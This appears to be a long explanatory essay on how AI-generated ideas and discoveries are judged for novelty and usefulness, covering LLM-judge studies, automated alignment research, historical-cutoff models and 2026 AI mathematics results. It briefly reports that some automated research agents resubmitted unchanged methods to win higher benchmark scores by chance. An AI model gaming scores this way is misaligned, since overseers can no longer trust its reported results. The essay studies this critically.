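Few evaluators can recruit thousands of scientists, so many use an LLM judge instead. Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions as the experts. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

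The judges' main fault was leniency. They scored most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the experts gave weak ones low scores, and explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference. This could mislead anyone applying the usefulness-and-novelty criterion. If a judge gives almost every answer a 7 for novelty, multiplying the usefulness and novelty scores ranks the answers almost entirely by usefulness.

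LLM judges also rated models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The average ratings were 7.30 against 6.20 from DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 against 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts' ratings did not support this difference. Simpler measures did no better. When an author had rated one hypothesis as more novel than another, counting new word sequences or measuring distance in meaning picked the same one about half the time, which is no better than chance.

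People don't agree very well either. Bao and colleagues analyzed reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed only 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. They also trained a model on the experts' ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses an author would call more novel. A model can therefore learn a pattern in experts' judgments of novelty, but the pattern is fairly weak.

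These judges were old models by late 2026. Newer ones do better in some setups, but their verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six judges on cases that should have been easy. From the submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they kept only top-rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and bottom-rated papers whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single attempt without access to the literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the top-rated papers. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and Claude ideas without knowing where they came from, and chose the human idea every time.

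One prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked the judge which was which. Another asked which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included a generated idea, removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and reversed or otherwise changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two contradictory verdicts can't both be right, so the judge was unstable even if some of the assumptions about novelty were wrong.

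An evaluator could not have avoided the problem by picking the judge that seemed steadier. On pairs of human ideas, the same change moved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7, but on generated ideas GPT-5.4's accuracy moved more.

More reasoning and access to related papers helped little. In one case, a judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after seeing separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a "direct combination of existing ingredients". This is a poor reason for rejection, since almost any invention combines things that existed before. Two systems designed to check novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

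As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.5 out of 100 at telling the novel papers from the generated ideas when the prompt didn't define novelty. But removing the definition made GPT-5.4 worse, so evaluators need a set of ideas that experts have already assessed to find out which prompt suits each judge. Sternlicht and colleagues also had the judges compare ideas from stronger and weaker models, as anyone ranking models by novelty would have to do. In these comparisons, changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

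### What buyers find novel and what they would buy

Ordinary consumers can judge products more easily than they can judge hypotheses in biology. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, used ideas for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. MBA students had produced 200 of them in 2021, before AI tools were common. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 produced 100 from the same instructions and another 100 after seeing six earlier ideas that had scored well. College-age Americans said how likely they were to buy each product, and a separate panel rated its novelty compared with other products they had seen.

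The last column of the table multiplies the two averages, to show what a simple version of the criterion would conclude.

| Source | Purchase intent | Novelty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.4% | 40.6% | 0.164 |
| GPT-4 | 46.4% | 36.7% | 0.170 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 49.3% | 36.1% | 0.178 |

The students scored higher on novelty, GPT-4 scored higher on usefulness, and GPT-4 was slightly ahead when the two ratings were multiplied. Other reasonable ways to combine the ratings give different answers. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 ideas that people most wanted to buy, which is what matters to a company that will develop only the best few. But when Terwiesch and colleagues counted the ideas above the median on both measures, the students and GPT-4 had the same number. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated, so an evaluator can't substitute one for the other.

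GPT-4's advantage over the students in purchase intent doesn't seem to come from describing its ideas more persuasively. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, and potential buyers were about as interested as before. But the students were probably already good at pitching, so GPT-4's writing might still give it an advantage over less practised writers. Purchase intent is also a forecast, like a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis, because nobody paid for any of these products.

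Rating ideas one at a time also misses repetition, since an idea may be new to a user the first time it appears but not when it is repeated. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students', and o3-mini, a model from 2025, repeatedly suggested desk organisers. Several later models produced more varied ideas than GPT-4, and a mixture of ideas from four companies' models was about as varied as the students' ideas. Firms that all use the same model may therefore get ideas similar to their competitors'.

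### Ideas that nobody was about to have

All these ratings depend on what judges consider novel after reading an idea. Another approach is to estimate beforehand which ideas a field's researchers are likely to have. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) looks for research directions that make sense given existing knowledge but are unlikely to be proposed by current researchers.

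They applied this to 16,068 papers about language models. Software broke each paper into short statements of a technique or mechanism, for example that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. Grouping similar statements gave a vocabulary of 273 "idea atoms", of which a typical paper uses about three. A possible research direction, *S*, is then a set of atoms, and it gets two scores:

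- Coherence, *C*, measures how well the atoms fit together. A small network learns from published papers to predict each atom from the ones before it, and *C* is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the atoms in *S*.
- Availability, *A*, measures how close the combination is to what existing researchers work on. A second model compares *S* with the published work of each of 39,791 authors, and *A* is the median similarity among the closest matches. Using the median means that one unusually versatile author isn't enough to make an idea count as available.

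After putting both scores on a common scale, Artiles and colleagues rank combinations by

*F* = (1 − *β*) · *C* − *β* · *A*

where *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the ranking favours unavailable ideas. Because the formula subtracts one score from the other instead of multiplying, a very unavailable combination can rank highly even if its parts barely fit together, the problem that Simonton avoided. At *β* = 1 the ranking ignores coherence altogether. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 to generate ideas.

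This comes close to calculating what a person with ordinary skill in a stated field and year would expect, which is the standard borrowed from patent law. However, availability depends only on what people publish, so a combination that many researchers tried and abandoned without writing it up may look unavailable. Coherence only shows that a combination resembles published research, not that it is useful.

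To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025, ranked 1,143,135 combinations of three atoms, and checked which ones appeared in papers from 2025. The top 10,000 by coherence alone included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared, 35.9 times as many as expected by chance. The atoms in most of those 762 had already occurred together in earlier papers. For combinations that were new in 2025, the best result came at *β* = 0.4, where the top 10,000 included 40 of 1,411, or 3.24 times as many as expected by chance.

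That is a modest success, but the method's best suggestions might count as failures in this test, because an idea that was truly unlikely to occur to anyone shouldn't turn up in a paper a year later. Artiles and colleagues accept that proper validation would take years. Two of them co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, so they have an interest in the outcome.

### Carrying the ideas out

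Artiles and colleagues also compared ideas on paper with the results of trying them. They took ten ideas each from their own method, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and random combinations of atoms, and had the same model write up all 40. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated the proposals. The team's method and Claude tied with an average of 4.03, while the random combinations got 3.75 and Gemini got 3.68. People who only read the proposals could hardly tell a random combination from one that a leading model had chosen.

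An automated system then refined the ideas, ran small experiments and wrote reports. An LLM judge compared the reports with their origin hidden, and the random ideas now came clearly last. They scored 0.30 on a scale where higher means a better average rank, compared with 0.63 for the new method, 0.57 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini. In a separate check, the judge's choices matched those of individual experts on 68% of report comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. Completed work may be easier for a language model to judge than a bare idea, although this judge was also newer than those Bao and colleagues tested.

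*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas by having researchers carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. This time 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, and the model's lead disappeared. Even the novelty scores fell, so reading a proposal seems to be an unreliable way to judge its novelty as well as its usefulness.

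The model in that experiment dates from 2024, and newer systems can test their own ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train undesirable behaviour, such as deception or flattery, out of small language models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several benchmarks before trying again. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

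For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven kinds of failure. They had up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic, where the study took place, reports that on deception, automated runs closed an average of 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the averages make the automated advantage look larger than it was.

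The comparison was also unequal, because the human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The automated score was the best of about 150 for each failure, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with some random error, we would expect the highest to be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value. The improvement wasn't all luck, because the leading methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

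Three Claude models with web search rated each idea's novelty on two separate scales from 1 to 100. Dissimilarity measured how far the idea's central mechanism was from published work, and surprise measured how unlikely a researcher would be to come up with the idea given the literature.

| Ideas | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human (30) | 45 | 42 |
| Automated, typical (30) | 37 | 33 |
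| Automated, winning (7) | 42 | 36 |

The human ideas were rated as more novel, but the automated ones worked better, much as with the students and GPT-4. These differences could easily be unreliable, because there were only seven winners and the judges were a panel of LLMs. However, LLM judges tend to find models' ideas more novel, which is the opposite of the result here.

In two further runs, the agents could only try methods that an LLM judge scored above 60 for surprise. This raised the winning method's surprise score from 39 to 64 for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong) and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the benchmarks, the more surprising methods did better on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. In longer simulated conversations, they did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. Requiring surprise therefore didn't consistently make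 the winning methods more useful.

### Surprise beforehand, usefulness afterwards

Usefulness is the half of the criterion that people can measure, provided they try the output. Whoever has the problem can judge it, or an evaluator can use a test that represents the problem well. Testing took about half an hour of training per method for Chen and colleagues' agents and more than 100 hours of work per idea for Si and colleagues' researchers. Testing a hypothesis in biology could take years.

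The quickest tests of usefulness are also the easiest to mistake for usefulness itself. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Some agents also resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A fast measure of usefulness therefore needs several different tests, including some that the system never sees.

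Novelty relative to a whole field is much harder to establish. A search can show that somebody has had an idea before, but failing to find it is weak evidence that the idea is new, and experts who read the same proposal often disagree about how novel it is. Waiting settles whether an idea is useful but not whether it was novel, because once an idea has succeeded, people find it hard to remember how unlikely it seemed.

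It is easier to measure whether an answer was unexpected to a particular user, provided she records her expectations before reading it. The hydrologist could list every fix she would consider, with a rough probability that each would work, before asking the model. If its answer isn't on her list, she has evidence that it was unexpected, and she will know by the end of the flood season whether it helped. After twenty such questions, she could count how many answers were useful and how many of those she hadn't listed. She should keep the two counts separate, because multiplying them into one score would hide the difference between a model that is reliable but obvious and one that is original but usually wrong.

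## What the AI discoveries of 2026 show, and who gets the credit

A whole field can't easily write down its expectations before asking a question, as the hydrologist can, but its publications up to a given date are a rough record of what it knew. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test for AGI based on such a record: train a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He thought current systems couldn't do it and that success was a few years away, according to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he calls this the "Einstein Test".

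The test makes both novelty and usefulness easy to judge. A model that has read nothing written after 1911 can't have copied general relativity, so the theory would be novel relative to its training data. A century of experiments has shown that the theory works, so we would already know the output is useful.

The test sets a very high standard, though. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, and we don't conclude that they were unintelligent. Failing would therefore be weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence, even though passing would be excellent evidence that it has it. Hassabis meant the test as a sign of full AGI, which he defines as having all the cognitive abilities that humans have.

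### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla tried a version of the test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained his first model, GPT-1900, only on text written before 1900. According to its model card, the second, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books and newspapers. Its training text stops just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so it covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, which came ten years before general relativity.

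The project doesn't seem to have settled the question. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions the project but still treats both success and failure as possible. Failure by such a small model would be weak evidence anyway. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, about the same as guessing, while a modern model of similar size got 51.6%. Some questions may have been unfair to a reader from 1900, but a model that scores this low is unlikely to reinvent physics.

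The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They tested whether it could learn Python, a programming language from the 1990s, from a few examples in the prompt. Its only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The decoder was new to the model and it worked, but writing it was a much smaller step than discovering general relativity would be.

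A cutoff is also hard to enforce. Some later text got through talkie's filters, and the model learned from it that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that the United Nations exists. More later material can get in when developers train a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during this training, and an earlier version ended up answering in the style of a modern list article. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from a short list of common function words, came from a passage written before 1914. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that simply telling a modern model to forget later events doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of them.

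The opposite problem is that the models were trained on too little text. All three projects used wholly or mainly English text, but Einstein published his major papers of the period in German. A physicist in 1911 who could read only English would have started well behind him.

Even a perfect cutoff wouldn't show how much the model had contributed. By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the model would start with one of the theory's central ideas. An examiner who knows general relativity might unintentionally reveal more by asking what would follow if space were curved. The examiner might also collect 10,000 answers and pick the one most like Einstein's, which nobody in 1911 could have done.

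Testing AI systems in invented worlds avoids the problem of leaked answers. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving them artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can invent simple theories of those worlds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach and divides a physicist's work into four steps: finding a regularity, stating it so that someone else can apply it, making predictions and reviewing the result. These are the steps of routine physics, and a model could do all of them well without matching Einstein.

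### Questions from papers the model hasn't read

Evaluators can also apply a cutoff to the best current models by testing them on papers published after their training. *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning* (Manso, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way from 260 papers in seven scientific fields. A program first discards papers, such as surveys and simulations, whose results nobody could reach by reasoning alone. It then turns each remaining paper into a question with only the premises needed to make the question clear. The model tries to answer the question and can use 22 software tools to check its steps.

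A separate judging system has the answer, the steps that any valid solution needs, acceptable alternative routes and a list of tempting mistakes. It grades the reasoning as well as the result, so a lucky guess shouldn't get full marks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved about 47% of the questions in quantum physics but only 22% in general relativity. Across all the papers, it fully solved about five times as many questions as o3, a model about a year older. Each attempt took roughly 20 minutes and cost $5.

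This is much better evidence about today's models than the historical experiments can give. But the questions come from finished papers, so somebody had already found a question worth asking that had an answer. Manso accepts that checking claims and building on results are essential to science, but says they aren't "the new idea itself".

Newer models do better still on physics calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

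Those few answers may be the most impressive by the standard of usefulness and novelty, because they surprised the experts and corrected their work. Evaluators who treated a benchmark's answer key as final would have marked these answers wrong. They could easily miss the unexpected answers that matter most unless they recheck cases where a strong model disagrees with the key.

### Who was surprised, and by what?

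Nobody has published the answer to an open problem, so there is no need to remove it from the training data. Experts have also usually said what answer they expect. For these reasons, the discoveries of 2026 are currently a better test of the criterion than any historical model.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, is one of the strongest cases. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information so that a checker can test it by reading a few symbols. The new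 code was neither of the two that specialists knew from earlier work, and she still suspected that a more natural one might work.

Moshkovitz was surprised by the proof's construction but not by its conclusion, though many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture. In Simonton's terms, the construction was unlikely to occur to anyone, even if the conclusion was not. The proof is useful because it shows researchers which approximations they can stop trying to improve. It was less useful, at least at first, for understanding why the conjecture is true, because Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

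Another result in the same release answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right source of ordinary, non-quantum answers. The model proved that it could, the opposite of what most specialists expected. But the proof gives no efficient way to build that source, which limits the result's practical use.

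The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is nearly the reverse case. Most mathematicians already believed it, and many theorems assumed it or a more general version. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the general version in November, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The timing was still a surprise. Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the night before he saw the news, someone at a dinner asked him whether such a proof was still several years away.

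Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the technique to Noam Elkies, who pioneered it in 2006. The new curves are discoveries, and they are useful to people studying whether ranks have a limit. But Elkies deserves much of the credit for the method, which the AI systems mostly helped extend.

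Nobody can yet say whether the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September meets the criterion of useful and unexpected output. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found something resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody knew what it did, so its usefulness was unknown. Its novelty was also in doubt. The finding was new to the published literature, but in CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there.

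### Navier–Stokes and the missing trail

The Copenhagen team had shared its work with Claude, which raises the question of whether the work could have reached Anthropic's agents. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

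Credit is harder to assign in a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

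The proof checker shows that the theorem is true, but not where the method came from. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a person can hear that an approach is promising without seeing any of the work. Such a hint can help a great deal on a problem where experts have spent decades on approaches that failed. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force. That is good evidence that they had a powerful approach, but it doesn't show how OpenAI arrived at its proof.

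The dispute also matters for defining intelligence. If the agents found the method themselves, they produced something almost nobody expected. If somebody told them which method to try, they still did an enormous amount of difficult mathematics, but the most surprising step was partly Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

Several things besides the model can contribute to a discovery, and each needs a different check.

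| Contributor | What it may supply | How to find out its share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known methods, or the answer itself | Search the data, or train a model without the relevant part |
| Prompt | The problem, and hints about the method | Publish the prompt, then remove the hints and try again |
| Harness | Memory, parallel agents, a proof checker | Run the model without them |
| Human guidance | Corrections, and decisions about which lead to follow | Publish the full record of the work |
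| Selection | A few successes from many attempts | Count every attempt |

Human guidance seems to have played a small part in most of OpenAI's October results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check the rest for hints. The papers are also little help in tracing where the ideas came from. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper "often irrelevant and confusing", and OpenAI promises better citations in future releases in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

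Even with perfect records, it is hard to estimate how likely an idea was to come up anyway, which is the probability *p* in Simonton's formula. Rival discoveries give some evidence. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that the two proofs give different bounds and that Anthropic's is stronger. People had failed to prove the statement since the 1970s, so the result was highly original by the standards of human history. But neither proof was indispensable, because if one company had never tried, the other's model would still have proved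 the statement.

### How rare facts lead to discoveries

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) directly studies the contribution of training data. It focuses on "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, the share of monofacts in a model's training data indicates how much probability a well-calibrated model should give to statements that don't appear in that data.

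Most unseen statements are false, so earlier researchers used this reasoning to explain why models hallucinate. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling. If each has a probability of being true between *α* and *β*, then

*α*/(1 − *α*) ≤ expected discoveries / expected false statements on the frontier ≤ *β*/(1 − *β*)

If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model will make, on average, one discovery for every false statement. If the chance is 10%, it will make one discovery for every nine false statements. A model that made no mistakes on the frontier could only be repeating what the data had already settled.

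The monofact rate, *μ*, also limits the total. If we ignore calibration errors and small samples, the probability that the model's next statement is a discovery lies between *α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* and *βμ*. Here *ρ* is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, meaning the data gives no reason to believe them. With *μ* = 0.2, *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the range is 1% to 10%.

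To test the theory, they trained models on datasets with different monofact rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The correct answers came from data newer than the models' original training. Models trained on more monofacts consistently made more discoveries, and the diversity of the data didn't explain the difference. Anyone who recorded a rare fact therefore made a small contribution, though nobody could say whose fact helped with a particular discovery. But these were small, controlled tasks with known answers, and the result may not carry over to a long proof by a leading model.

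### 372 results from 4,000 problems

The number of failures matters when judging these discoveries. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and within a day it had withdrawn three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The figure of 722 alone makes the model look more successful than it was, because it counts only the successes. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

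The hit rate is therefore 372/4,000, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, lowers the hit rate to 5.9%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably for a different set of problems. A hit rate is hard to interpret without a description of the problems, because leaving out the hard ones raises it.

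A 9.3% success rate is still extraordinary for open problems. A mathematician who made progress on one in eleven of the problems that had defeated her colleagues would be among the best in history. The rate is also far higher than that of a script that prints every possible definition. But we would learn more about the model's judgment if we knew how often it reported having no solution in the other 3,600 or so cases, rather than producing a confident but wrong proof for somebody else to weed out.

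The failures were cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failure cost as much as a success, the 4,000 attempts together cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

Checking a result can also take little work. With a Lean proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the right problem. One result in the release shows that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the primes are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines. But only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Mathematicians have to read the others, and 14 needed repairs within days.

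Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a model proposed 4,000 treatments and 9.3% of them worked, the same share as in mathematics. Clinical trials might detect 80% of the treatments that work and wrongly approve 5% of those that don't. They would then approve about 298 good treatments and 181 useless ones, so 38% of the apparent successes would be false. Thousands of patients would also have taken useless or harmful drugs in the trials. A hit rate that is excellent in mathematics could therefore be unacceptable in medicine, even if the model were equally good at having ideas in both.

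### Do models only recombine?

Critics often claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. Aaronson makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots" in his title about the Riemann hypothesis. The phrase dates from 2021 and describes systems that repeat patterns of language without understanding.

One of the October results shows how little it explains to say that models "only" recombine existing work. The paper on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which almost anyone would call recombination. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved" without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. People had both methods but hadn't managed to combine them. If this is recombination, then recombining existing work doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians,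 who also borrow from earlier work.

The new code in the Unique Games proof is good evidence against the stronger claim that models never produce a component that isn't already in their training data. Moshkovitz, who knew the field well enough to recognise an ordinary variation on a known code, compared this one to the work of aliens. A search of the training data might still find a distant precursor.

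A better objection is that nearly all these discoveries answer questions that people had already stated precisely. Einstein thought that scientists have to reach the basic principles of a theory by an intuitive jump, because no logical path leads to them from observations. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports Zahavy's argument that language models can generalise from data and are getting better at deduction but can't make this jump. It notes that this limit is disputed, because laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions from an AI system's hypotheses. A proof of an old conjecture doesn't settle the dispute, because the mathematician who posed the conjecture had already supplied the goal. David Deutsch's demand that a thinker choose its own problems is close to this objection. Hassabis's test would still be informative after a year of solved conjectures for the same reason.

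*EurekaBench* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that had to run experiments in six sciences and discover a mechanism that explained what they observed. The agents beat human scientists at predicting the data but fell well short on the scientific insights that their mechanisms supported. For example, an agent can accurately predict a reactor's power output without finding out why the output changes.

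Someone who defines intelligence by generality will also want more evidence. The October release covers most broad areas of mathematics, but every problem in it is precisely stated. A model could solve hundreds of them and still be poor at planning an experiment or dealing with an unhappy client.

The cases provide even less evidence about mechanism. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not whether the model found a step by reasoning about why it should work or by making a thousand blind attempts. Terence Tao's term "cleverness" is meant to mark this difference. Records of the failed attempts would help to distinguish the two, but OpenAI has published summaries of the attempts for only ten of its October results.

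## One model under each definition

OpenAI's most famous discoveries of 2026 came from models it hasn't released, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society makes this point about the Navier–Stokes proof. A more capable internal model produced it, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Formalising and verifying the proof was difficult, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

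Astra's record is long enough to apply each definition to it. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but Brockman and Huang were talking about the original when they said that AGI had arrived.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and unexpected output | Intelligent on some occasions, but nobody knows how often | Two new results on gaps between primes |
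| Useful work alone | Very useful, but not shown to outperform people at most paid work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Generality | Broad but uneven | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Adaptability | Learns one kind of unfamiliar game better than a typical person | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Mechanism | No verdict | Notes that record rules and plans, but mostly hidden reasoning |

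Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese column about the release, argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a system that had crossed the threshold would end the argument. This doesn't follow, because someone who defines intelligence by its mechanism could reject a system that did everything well. The argument could therefore continue however capable the models became.

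The prime-number results are Astra's best evidence of intelligence if intelligence means producing useful and unexpected output. For more than a decade, the best result showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Both results are useful to number theorists and probably surprised many of them. But "helped" could mean anything from supplying the main idea to doing routine calculations, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

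The scores for useful work are hard to interpret. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, but that score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 69% on its own version of the test. Astra's score was more than double that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's results but only 15% higher in Artificial Analysis's. None of these figures compares Astra with a person doing the same work, which is the comparison that OpenAI's charter requires.

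The AGI Society also assessed Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The list includes several tests that a benchmark score can't replace, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which requires doing the jobs people are paid for. The Society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The missing results aren't evidence for or against Astra's generality, but they limit how confidently anyone can call it general. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that this gap will ever close completely, saying in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single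 test.

### Ten tasks and a bet

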